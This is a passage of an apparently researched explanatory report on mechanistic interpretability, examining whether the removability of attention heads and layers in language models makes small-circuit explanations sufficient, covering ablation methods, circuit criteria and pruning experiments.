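# Does redundancy in large language models make small-circuit explanations sufficient?

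## What small circuits claim, and what it means for a part to be redundant

A large language model is a neural network that continues a passage of text by scoring every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these models by tracing their outputs to particular parts inside them. Two observations have shaped the field. Engineers can delete many parts of a trained model with little loss on standard benchmarks, and researchers can reproduce single behaviours, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence, with a small subset of the parts. Together, these observations suggest that we can understand a model by understanding only the few parts that matter. Whether that is true depends on why the other parts can be removed.

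### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier parts have added. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

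A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier token, takes a weighted mix of information from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. The heads in a layer run in parallel and independently. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. The MLP block then works on each position separately. It feeds the vector through a row of neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries, and adds its own result to the stream. In this report, "component" means a head, an MLP block or a whole layer, treated as one removable part.

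Leaving out a normalisation step, one layer comes to this:

y = x + h₁(x) + … + hₙ(x)

x′ = y + m(y)

Here x is the stream entering the layer, h₁ to hₙ are the heads, m is the MLP block and x′ is the stream leaving. Because x′ is a sum, removing a term leaves a vector of the usual size, and the rest of the model still runs. Removing h₁ removes its direct effect, meaning what it adds to the final scores, and also changes the input of every later component.

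### Ablation, and what goes in the gap

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means running the model with that component's output overwritten and comparing the result with a normal run. Engineers prune a component by permanently deleting it to make the model smaller.

It is hard to decide what should replace a removed component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over some set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate resample ablation with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". One runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves a component's output, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved output substituted and measures how far the scores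 shift from "Rome" towards "Paris".

These methods can give different results for the same component. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may depend on the average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation keeps that average and removes only what varies across the prompts. If a component's output hardly changes from one question to the next, zeroing it may spoil the answer even though swapping in its value from another question has no effect. Yavuz (2026) describes such neurons in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. The model needs their constant output, but there is no sign that they carry information about the particular question.

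Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of damage from replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value itself, which can lead later components to process the input as though it were a different one, or push them into states that never arose in training. Only damage from deletion is evidence that the component was useful on this input, so a badly chosen replacement makes the component look more important than it is. To reduce this problem, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage and use it as the replacement.

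Resampling can also err in the opposite direction. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts are both English sentences about where a landmark is. A component that handles English grammar may give much the same output on both, so swapping the outputs wouldn't show whether the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore limit any such result to the prompts tested.

### What a circuit is and how to test one

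Since components communicate through the residual stream, one can draw a model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to any later one that reads its output. A circuit is a subgraph proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They add that the circuit one finds depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and scores the result.

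Running a circuit C by itself means ablating everything outside it. F(C) is the circuit's average score on the task when run this way, and F(M) is the average score of the full model M. The score is often the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next token minus that of a chosen wrong one. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests based on these scores, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists the same three as the criteria for evaluating circuits.

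Faithfulness means that the gap |F(C) − F(M)| is small, so that the circuit performs the task about as well as the whole model.

Completeness means that the circuit includes every component the model uses for the task. The test is to knock out the same subset K of the circuit from both the circuit C and the model M, then compare how well each performs. The difference |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K. If the model can still do the task without K but the circuit cannot, the model is using something that the circuit lacks. The number of subsets doubles with each added component, so researchers test only a sample of them. When K is empty, the formula reduces to faithfulness, so an unfaithful circuit cannot count as complete. Niels and Iván, in a LessWrong post on these metrics, regard this as a flaw because a bad completeness score may then add no new information.

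Minimality requires every component v in the circuit C to make a difference once some set K of the other components is removed. Formally, for each v there must be some K ⊆ C∖{v} for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) defines a circuit as sufficient if ablating the rest of the model preserves performance, and as necessary if ablating the circuit lowers performance. Faithfulness tests sufficiency. Sufficiency and necessity don't imply each other. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes task-specific heads that are necessary but not sufficient, because the model does badly at the task without them but they also need the rest of the model to do it well. Redundancy produces the reverse case, a circuit that is sufficient but not necessary.

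### Two paths, one output

A toy model illustrates the reverse case. Suppose two paths, A and B, feed one output, and each carries 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. The output can combine them as OR (1 if either path carries 1), as AND (1 only if both do), or as a sum to which each intact path contributes 0.5.

| Combination | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
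| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the proposed circuit for the OR row is {A}. Running it alone means ablating B, and the output is still 1, so |F(C) − F(M)| is zero and the circuit is sufficient and perfectly faithful. But if K = {A}, the circuit without K is empty and scores 0, while the model without K still has B and scores 1. The difference of 1 is the largest possible, so {A} is incomplete. It is also not unique, because {B} gets the same results on every test, including faithfulness. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the missing property identifiability, which means that only one explanation qualifies under fixed criteria. A researcher who found {A} and described it in perfect detail would wrongly predict that deleting A ends the behaviour.

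The complete circuit is {A, B}, which is also minimal by Wang and colleagues' definition, because A makes a difference once B is removed. But most people who want a minimal circuit want a small one, and {A, B} is not minimal in that sense. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality for a faithful circuit. From weakest to strongest, a circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal breaks it, locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it, subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it, and cardinally minimal if the model contains no smaller faithful circuit. Under OR, {A, B} is not even quasi-minimal, because it stays faithful when either component is removed, while {A} is cardinally minimal.

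So a search that rewards small, faithful circuits favours the incomplete one. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse circuits as combinations of these same three gates. They derive the general result that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness keeps every input to an AND or a sum, but only one input to each OR, no matter which. They measure completeness more simply than Wang and colleagues do, by removing the circuit from the model and checking that performance collapses. {A} fails this test too, because B still works when A is removed.

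The table also shows why removing components one at a time can mislead. Under a sum, the losses from removing each path separately add up to the loss from removing both. Under AND they add up to twice that loss, and under OR they add up to zero, even though the two paths together are the whole mechanism. For OR-like structures, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend reversing the experiment by starting from a run on a corrupted prompt and restoring one component at a time to its clean value. Restoring either A or B then brings the behaviour back, but under AND the same procedure finds neither path. Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a component's importance may not be a property of the component itself, since it can depend on what else is present.

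Removing one component at a time can also make unnecessary components look necessary. Niels and Iván imagine a component that performs a task perfectly by itself, plus two others that always add +1 and −1, respectively, to the same sum. Removing either of the two makes the output wrong, so each looks necessary, but removing both leaves the output unchanged because their contributions cancel.

### From removable parts to an explained model

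With these terms in place, the shortcut comes to an argument in three steps:

1. Most components of a model are removable with little loss.
2. So a few components carry the behaviour.
3. So a description of those few explains the model.

The move to step 2 can conceal a shift from claiming that each part can be removed alone to claiming that all of them can be removed together. When two paths are joined by OR, the model can lose either one but not both. Pruning many components at once is stronger evidence than ablating them one at a time, though it still shows only that the remaining parts suffice for the test in use. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) call the assumption behind this step the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, which holds that a given function sits in one mechanism, or very nearly one. They describe the assumption as central to circuit research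 and "largely implicit". The move to step 3 has a separate weakness, since a sufficient circuit covers only the task and prompts used to test it, and a model does many other things.

A component may be removable for different reasons. It may do nothing, duplicate another component, serve as a backup whose contribution shows only when another component is gone, or matter only on inputs that the test leaves out. These reasons lead to different predictions about what happens if one removes more components or tests a wider range of inputs.

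| Why the component is removable | Remove it along with others, same test | Remove it alone, wider test |
|---|---|---|
| It does nothing | No added loss | No loss |
| It duplicates another component | Large loss once the duplicate goes too | Little loss, as long as the duplicate also handles the new inputs |
| It is a backup for another component | Large loss once that component goes too | Little loss, unless that component fails on the new inputs |
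| It works on inputs the test leaves out | No added loss | Loss on those inputs |

Removing several components together, however many, can't distinguish an idle component from one that does work the test doesn't measure, if the test stays the same. A benchmark score therefore can't prove that a layer is surplus.

Joint removal exposes both duplicates and backups, so it can't tell them apart. Measuring their direct effect in the undisturbed model can, because only duplicates contribute to the output there. In a second toy model from Niels and Iván, a component B₁ inhibits B₂ during normal operation, and B₂ does the job only after B₁ is ablated. Makou and colleagues and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* both distinguish this kind of compensation, called self-repair, from several mechanisms coexisting in ordinary operation. The distinction matters for step 3 because if the spare parts are only backups,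 one can still say that the model normally runs on the primary circuit, with the backups as an important qualification. If they are duplicates, the primary circuit is an incomplete account even of normal operation.

The reasons can also combine. Wang and colleagues think it unlikely that training would select for perfectly redundant modules, but they expect more redundancy on a narrow subset of a model's inputs. Two heads could then do the same job on the test but different jobs on other inputs. Ablating both on the test would reveal the shared job, but finding the different jobs would require a wider test. The three-step argument is safe only where the removable components do nothing, which a small loss on one test cannot establish.

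The literature has three broad answers to what the redundancy means, and each could be right about different behaviours in the same model. Bair and colleagues propose, as a general organising principle of transformers, that capabilities are localised in a few heads. Chen and colleagues, who criticise functional anisotropy, hold that behaviour is spread over many partly redundant mechanisms, so any discovered circuit is one of several valid realisations. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the apparent redundancy to narrow tests. This fits the contrast that *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) draws between picking an answer from a list and writing one out.

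## Removing attention heads

The evidence that most attention heads can be removed goes back to two 2019 papers, both largely about machine translation. A translation transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. It uses attention within the encoder, within the decoder, and from the decoder to the encoder. Both papers score translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a machine's translation overlaps with a human's.

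### Two pruning experiments from 2019

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested an English-to-French translation model with 96 heads in each of those three places. They also tested BERT, a 144-head language model, after training it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first zeroed one head at a time. In the translation model's encoder, only 8 of the 96 heads made a statistically significant difference, and for four of them, removing the head improved the translations. The largest loss from removing any one head was 0.53 BLEU, against a baseline of 36.05.

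Next they removed heads cumulatively across the whole model. Nobody can test every combination of 288 heads, so they needed a ranking. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable ξₕ, which equals 1 for an intact head and 0 for a missing one, and gave the head this score:

Iₕ = E |∂L/∂ξₕ|

Here L is the model's error on an input and E is the average over inputs. The score estimates how much the error would change if the head were turned down slightly. The absolute value keeps inputs where the head helps from cancelling inputs where it hurts. Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring heads first, and could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped sharply. BERT could lose 50 or 60% on three other tasks, so the number of spare heads depends on the task even for one architecture.

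As in the toy model with two paths, a head that is safe to remove alone may not be safe to remove along with others. Removing almost any single encoder head caused no detectable loss, but removing more than a fifth of the heads across the whole model hurt performance. This is probably partly because many heads duplicate or back up one another and partly because many losses too small to detect add up. Ranking heads by the loss from removing each one alone also gave a worse pruning order than ranking them by the gradient score.

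Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share by letting the model adapt. They gave every head a gate, a number that multiplies its output, and trained an already finished model further to minimise

translation error + λ × (expected number of open gates)

The number of open gates has no useful gradient, so during training each gate takes random values, with some probability of being exactly 0, and the penalty is the sum of the gates' probabilities of being nonzero. A larger λ closes more gates. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully shut. On one English-to-Russian dataset, the model came within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with only 10 of the encoder's 48 heads left, and on subtitles it came within 0.25 with 4. With 17 heads left, the encoder still had a head for every function that Voita and colleagues had identified in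 the original, such as attending to the neighbouring word, linking a verb to its subject, or picking out the rarest word in the sentence.

Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned its heads. They froze the decoder so that it could not take over functions the encoder lost, but some of the remaining encoder heads did. Heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track syntax as well. The result therefore shows that four encoder heads can be enough after retraining, but not that the original encoder relied on those four. Even a perfect description of them would describe a different network. Michel and colleagues removed heads without changing the other weights, so their less dramatic percentages are a better guide to the original model.

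Heads that a finished model can lose may still have helped it learn. When Voita and colleagues trained new models from scratch with the same reduced layout of heads, the new models did worse than the pruned ones. With 58 of 144 heads, the pruned model scored 29.36 and the new one 28.95, against 29.6 for the full model. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller translation model at successive points in its training and found all heads about equally important in the first epochs (passes through the data). They could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score only from around the tenth epoch. So importance becomes concentrated in fewer heads during training.

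In at least one setting, some heads really are surplus. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model with H heads, whose task depends on F hidden features. For two variants of the usual attention formula, one can prune roughly H − F heads without significant loss, which leaves about one head per feature. If language models work at all like this, the number of removable heads depends on how many features the test requires. For example, if a model had 200 features and a benchmark needed only 20 of them, the heads for the other 180 would seem unnecessary.

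### A few heads with large effects

Experiments on newer models provide different evidence for concentration by finding heads whose removal severely damages performance on one task. Bair and colleagues zeroed five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by about 41 percentage points, while its average on four general benchmarks fell by one point. In Qwen2.5-7B the maths loss was about 60 points. *HydraHead* (2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448 heads. Ablating the top 1% or so ruined the model's ability to find a planted fact in a long text, while ablating the same number of random heads did far less damage.

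Most of the Llama loss came from two heads. Earlier researchers had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of the search. The evidence for the other three heads is weaker. Bair and colleagues find heads by removing random subsets and fitting a regression that adds up each head's separate effect and treats interactions between heads as noise. At their largest budget, the search recovered on average only about half of the top five heads identified by ablating heads one at a time. The additive assumption also works better for heads that have no substitute than for duplicates.

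They also had to filter out what they call universal heads, which are mostly in the first two layers. Removing one damages many tasks at once. Without one of these heads, Llama 3.1 8B answered every problem in one coding set with the same prime-number function. Such a head is necessary for maths and for code, but describing it wouldn't explain how the model does either.

### Grouped-query attention and circuit size

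Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of a model's attention is a better predictor than its size of how many heads a behaviour depends on. If so, behaviours in many large models may be concentrated in a few heads, which would make those models easier to analyse than researchers tend to assume.

An attention head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each token it can attend to. It matches the query against the keys to set the weights, then uses the weights to mix the values and passes on the result. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head keeps its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. Engineers adopted grouped-query attention to save memory, because a model generating text has to store keys and values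 for all the earlier tokens.

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, on three tasks. The first was indirect object identification, such as completing "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". In the second, a pair of tokens appears in a random sequence, the first token of the pair later appears again, and the model should predict the second. The third was recall of simple facts, such as the capital of France. Venkatesh counted how many heads had to be ablated to destroy 80% of performance, starting with those whose removal did the most damage.

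| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated tokens | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts the model itself knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts all three in the family know | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Pythia 160M has no measurable ability on the repeated-token task, so its entry there means little. For the smallest Qwen model on facts, the paper's text gives eight ablations where its table gives one.)

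The contrast is large on facts, where Venkatesh had to ablate 135 of Pythia 160M's 144 heads. But the summary that multi-head models spread their circuits over "tens to hundreds of heads" doesn't fit the indirect-object task, where two to five heads are enough in Pythia, or the facts that Pythia 6.9B knows, where four are enough.

The counts also use different units. Each ablation in Qwen removes a key-value head and the contributions of all the query heads that share it, which number seven in the 0.5B and 7B models and six in the 1.5B. Venkatesh acknowledges this sharing, and the rankings reflect it, since the five top-scoring indirect-object heads in each Qwen model all belong to a single group. Counted in query heads, Qwen's "one head" is six or seven, which is more than Pythia needs for the same task. Most of the gap on facts remains after this conversion, but the gap on repeated tokens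 may not, since six separate key-value heads in the 7B model would serve 42 query heads.

The single Qwen head may also not be a circuit for the task at all. In the 1.5B and 7B models, it is in the first layer for both names and facts. Bair and colleagues independently list a first-layer head of Qwen2.5-7B among their universal heads. Zeroing that head lowers scores by about 40 points on maths and 43 on code, and it belongs to the same key-value group that Venkatesh found for names. This looks more like an early bottleneck for many tasks than the place where the model works out who received the mango. Venkatesh's controls ablate heads in other layers, which shows that the location matters but not that the damage is specific to the task. In the two smaller Qwen models, the ablation also makes the wrong name score higher than the right one. If the ablation only removed information about the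 names, the two should score about equally, so part of the damage may come from the zeros themselves, a problem that Li and Janson call spoofing.

The same Qwen head dominates on easy and hard facts, while Pythia's top heads change. A general bottleneck would also explain the Qwen head's stability, which Venkatesh considers promising for safety monitoring. But if everything passes through that head, watching it might reveal little about which behaviour is under way.

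Grouped-query attention may not be the cause of the difference between the two families, because they also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh prompted them in different formats for the facts task. Venkatesh concedes most of this and says that isolating the effect would take matched models, trained with and without grouped-query attention. The results of Bair and colleagues can't isolate it either, because all six of their models use the grouped design. Sharing values could plausibly create bottlenecks, since removing a shared part does more damage than removing an unshared one. But that damage would reflect how much one ablation removes, and wouldn't imply that the behaviour needs less of the network.

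### Whether a head persists across training runs

Even if a researcher finds the few heads that matter for a task, the description may not apply to another training run of the same model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained the same models repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. They tested 26 designs of 2 to 12 layers, with 50 runs each for the smaller ones and 5 each for those the size of GPT-2 small. They scored each head by comparing its attention pattern on a set of prompts with that of every head in the same layer of another run, keeping the best match, and averaging over the runs. A score of 1 means that every run produced a head with the same pattern.

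In an 8-layer model, the average fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least repeatable and the least like their neighbours, and longer prompts increased the mismatch. Unstable heads also mattered more to performance in later layers than in earlier ones, though Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and noisy. The residual stream was much more consistent than the heads that write to it. Switching from the Adam training algorithm to AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads more repeatable in the deeper models, with almost no loss in performance.

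Researchers can still explain one particular trained model, since its heads stay where they are. But a finding such as "head 3 in layer 5 does X" is established only for those weights, and researchers would have to check it again after retraining. A single head may also be the wrong unit of explanation. If separate runs reach similar residual streams through different heads, the way the work divides among heads is partly arbitrary. Voita and colleagues saw something related within one network, when the remaining heads took over the functions of pruned ones.

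The largest of these models has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The score can also overstate or understate stability. It compares heads' attention patterns but not their outputs, so two heads could match perfectly and still pass on different information. And if another run split a function differently between two heads, the score would count it as unstable even if the pair did the same job.

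### A stress test for what a head does

Removing a head can show that it is necessary, but researchers usually also want to say what it does. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this step from necessity to function in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The tests used short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

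The four tests get progressively harder. The first is whether ablating the head damages performance on the task. The second is whether a simple classifier can identify the type of problem from the head's output. The third is whether restoring the ablated head's original output on the same prompt undoes the damage. The fourth is whether moving that output into a different prompt moves the computation with it.

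One head in Qwen's first layer did well in every test on clock times except the last. Removing the set of five heads that it leads hurt the task selectively, and restoring this head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. In the last test, Quirke copied the head's output from a prompt that asked for addition of times into a matched prompt that asked for subtraction. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, more than tripling its probability, but copying from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. So the head carried general context from the source prompt and no specific instruction to add. It belongs to the same first-layer group that appears in the work of Venkatesh and of Bair and colleagues.

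Quirke reports eight cases, each a single head or a set of five, in which restoring the heads' output over the prompt repaired most of the damage. All eight failed to transfer. In some, the copied output had almost no effect, and in others the controls changed the answer just as much. Removing another Qwen head had the largest effect in the arithmetic results, but further checks showed that the damage was not specific to arithmetic.

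This is strong evidence against inferring a head's role from its ablation score, but weaker evidence that the roles don't exist. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a transferable state known to be there. When the receiving prompt left the task open, transferring a known task signal raised success from 27% to 80%. The same signal had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, as the prompts in the head tests do. In a small purpose-built transformer, a transferred signal did override the prompt in one of three training runs. A head might also do what a researcher thinks it does, but only together with other components that the experiment didn't transfer, like the heads that Bair and colleagues found necessary but insufficient.

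### What the spare heads do on other inputs

Ablation shows that heads differ greatly in how much they affect performance on a given test, and the ranking partly carries over to other data. Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head removals on text from a different domain and found a correlation above 0.5 between the heads' effects on the two datasets. But each comparison used the same task for both datasets, translation in one and sentence inference in the other, so the check doesn't show whether a head with no effect on either dataset matters for other tasks.

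Whether a head seems safe to remove can depend on the kind of text used to test it. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which Guo and colleagues zeroed individual heads of Llama-2-7B and measured the effect on its predictions. The effect could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, which hosts computer code. A head that was dormant on Wikipedia text could be removed without harming predictions on that text. An engineer who tested only on Wikipedia would have good reason to prune that head but wouldn't know what it does for code.

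## Removing whole layers

Deleting a whole layer removes all its attention heads and its MLP block, so it is a harsher test of redundancy than deleting heads. The residual stream then passes unchanged from the previous layer to the next. Engineers like the method because the smaller model runs faster on ordinary hardware. Shrestha and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.3 times from removing a quarter of the layers.

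### How engineers choose the layers

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, rank layers by how much each one changes the direction of the stream. They call the score Block Influence:

BI = 1 − E[cos(x, x′)]

Here x and x′ are again the stream entering and leaving the layer, and E is the average over the tokens in a sample of text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a layer that barely changes the stream's direction scores close to 0. Men and colleagues delete the lowest-scoring layers, wherever they are in the model.

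Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, cut out one continuous span instead. For n layers starting at layer ℓ, they compute the angular distance between the stream entering the span and the stream leaving it:

d(ℓ, n) = (1/π) arccos(cos(x_ℓ, x_ℓ₊ₙ))

They measure this distance at the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole text, and remove the span of layers with the smallest distance. They also try a cruder rule that needs no measurement: keep the final layer and delete backwards, starting from the second-to-last.

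Both scores tend to pick deep layers, and Men and colleagues offer an explanation. Most current models rescale the stream before each head and MLP block reads it. Each layer therefore adds a vector of roughly constant size, while the stream grows longer as the additions accumulate. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. Its Block Influence is about 0.106 if the stream has length 2, but about 0.005 if the stream has length 10. A low score therefore means that a layer's contribution is small compared with what is already in the stream, but later layers may still use that contribution.

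*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves that a layer's score can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the layer significantly affects performance, because later layers can amplify a small change. Compared with the actual loss from removing each layer, cosine similarity was wrong about a layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases, though this figure doesn't measure the size of the errors. However, Men and colleagues found that removing layers with higher Block Influence generally does more damage.

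### What survived in 2024

Men and colleagues removed 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B without retraining it. The model's score on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 55.0 to 52.2 according to the paper's text, or to 54.69 according to its results table. Removing nine of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers lowered its score from 45.39 to 43.96. Taken alone, these scores suggest that about a quarter of each model's layers did very little.

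The same pruned Llama-2-7B could no longer summarise. On XSum, a test of writing one-sentence summaries of news articles, its score fell from 19.40 to 0.67. The 13B model's score fell less, from 23.45 to 17.59. Men and colleagues acknowledge that pruning hurts performance more on writing tasks than on multiple-choice ones, and suspect that errors accumulate as a model writes.

They also pruned a copy of Llama-2-7B with its weights stored at lower precision and measured its perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token of ordinary text as a number of equally likely options. Removing nine layers raised the MMLU score slightly, from 43.17 to 43.35, even though perplexity rose about fivefold, from 8.03 to 40.78.

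Gromov and colleagues removed layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, then gave each pruned model a short training run, called healing, to repair the damage. Healing used up to 328 million tokens of web text and an efficient method called QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. As more layers were removed, MMLU scores stayed nearly flat and then dropped sharply to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop came after the removal of 45–55% of layers in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen family. Gromov and colleagues proposed that either pretraining makes poor use of the deeper layers or the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge.

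Other measurements in their paper suggest that the deeper layers do contribute. The healed models' loss on web text rose steadily with each layer removed, even in the range where MMLU scores were flat. In Llama-2-70B, any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts.

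HellaSwag is itself a multiple-choice test, so damage from removing layers can show up in that format. It also doesn't always show up when a model writes at length. When Llama-2-70B wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its scores again stayed fairly flat as layers were removed. But the unpruned model scored only about 43% that way, compared with about 69% when it answered directly, so its score had less room to fall.

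### The same questions scored in different ways

Song and colleagues removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions using different methods. When they compared the probabilities each model gave to the listed options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to generate text until it reached an answer, removing middle and deeper layers also caused large drops in score. Since the questions and the removed layers were the same, the middle and deeper layers appeared unnecessary only because of the scoring method.

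This fits poorly with the flat curve that Gromov and colleagues found for written-out MMLU answers. But Song and colleagues used much smaller models and did no healing, so their models could not adapt to the missing layers.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) found an even larger mismatch in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*. Using the simplest search, they made two versions of Qwen3-8B, each with nine layers removed. They chose the layers for one version to raise perplexity on web text as little as possible, and for the other to preserve the model's preference for right over wrong answers on commonsense questions. They then tested both versions on six question sets with fixed answer options.

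| Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1% | 16 |
| Nine layers removed, chosen by perplexity | 54.7% | 32 |
| Nine layers removed, chosen by commonsense answers | 53.3% | about 54,000 |

The last model could hardly predict ordinary text, yet its accuracy was within two points of the other pruned model's. Pruning by the perplexity standard mostly removed neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the network, while pruning by the commonsense standard removed more scattered ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on the test used to find it and is not a fixed property of the model. They note that they changed the kind of text and the scoring rule together, so they can't say which matters more, and they ran each setting with only one random seed.

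### Healing on a model's own answers

The losses on writing tasks might only mean that earlier researchers healed their models badly. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by removing 25% of the layers from four instruction-tuned models and healing each one on answers its unpruned version had given to tens of thousands of prompts. This generally worked better than training on the answers supplied with the dataset.

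The table gives retention, which is the pruned model's score as a percentage of the original's. Layers were selected for removal by Block Influence, and the pruned model was then healed on a dataset called Dolci. The "choosing" column averages seven multiple-choice tests. In HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the model has to write working code.

| Model | Choosing | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum | Average of the four writing tests |
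|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 | 46.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 6.6 | 42.1 |

Llama did best, keeping about 90% of its performance on tasks that involve choosing an answer and 63.4% on tasks that involve writing one. These averages combine tasks with very different results. Three of the models still summarised fairly well, while Mistral almost entirely lost the ability. On MBPP+, Mistral's healed copy solved only 9.3% of the problems, which counts as keeping 71.5% of its performance because the original did little better.

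Shrestha and colleagues then tried to give the pruned models the best possible chance at maths. They had each unpruned model write eight answers to every GSM8K training problem, then trained its pruned version on those answers for two passes, this time updating all the weights. For Qwen, they had also chosen which layers to remove by testing which removals least harmed its performance on GSM8K.

| Model | Pruned, before healing | Best after healing | Original |
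|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 11.3% | 46.1% |

None of the three models got back to its original level, but these scores aren't upper limits on recovery. Llama had already reached 60.1% on GSM8K with the less compute-intensive method and the more general Dolci prompts, higher than its score after the supposedly more favourable training. Mistral had reached 18.2% with the same method and prompts, and 28.5% after a further round of reinforcement learning on maths problems, although its score fell sharply as that training continued. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the training recipe rather than the missing layers.

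### Lost arithmetic and unmatched brackets

A pruned model might fail at maths because it can't sustain a long answer, even though it can still calculate. One pruned model in the study used the right steps on a word problem but computed 32 × 6 as 364. To find out whether such errors reflect a real loss of arithmetic, Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time and tested calculation separately.

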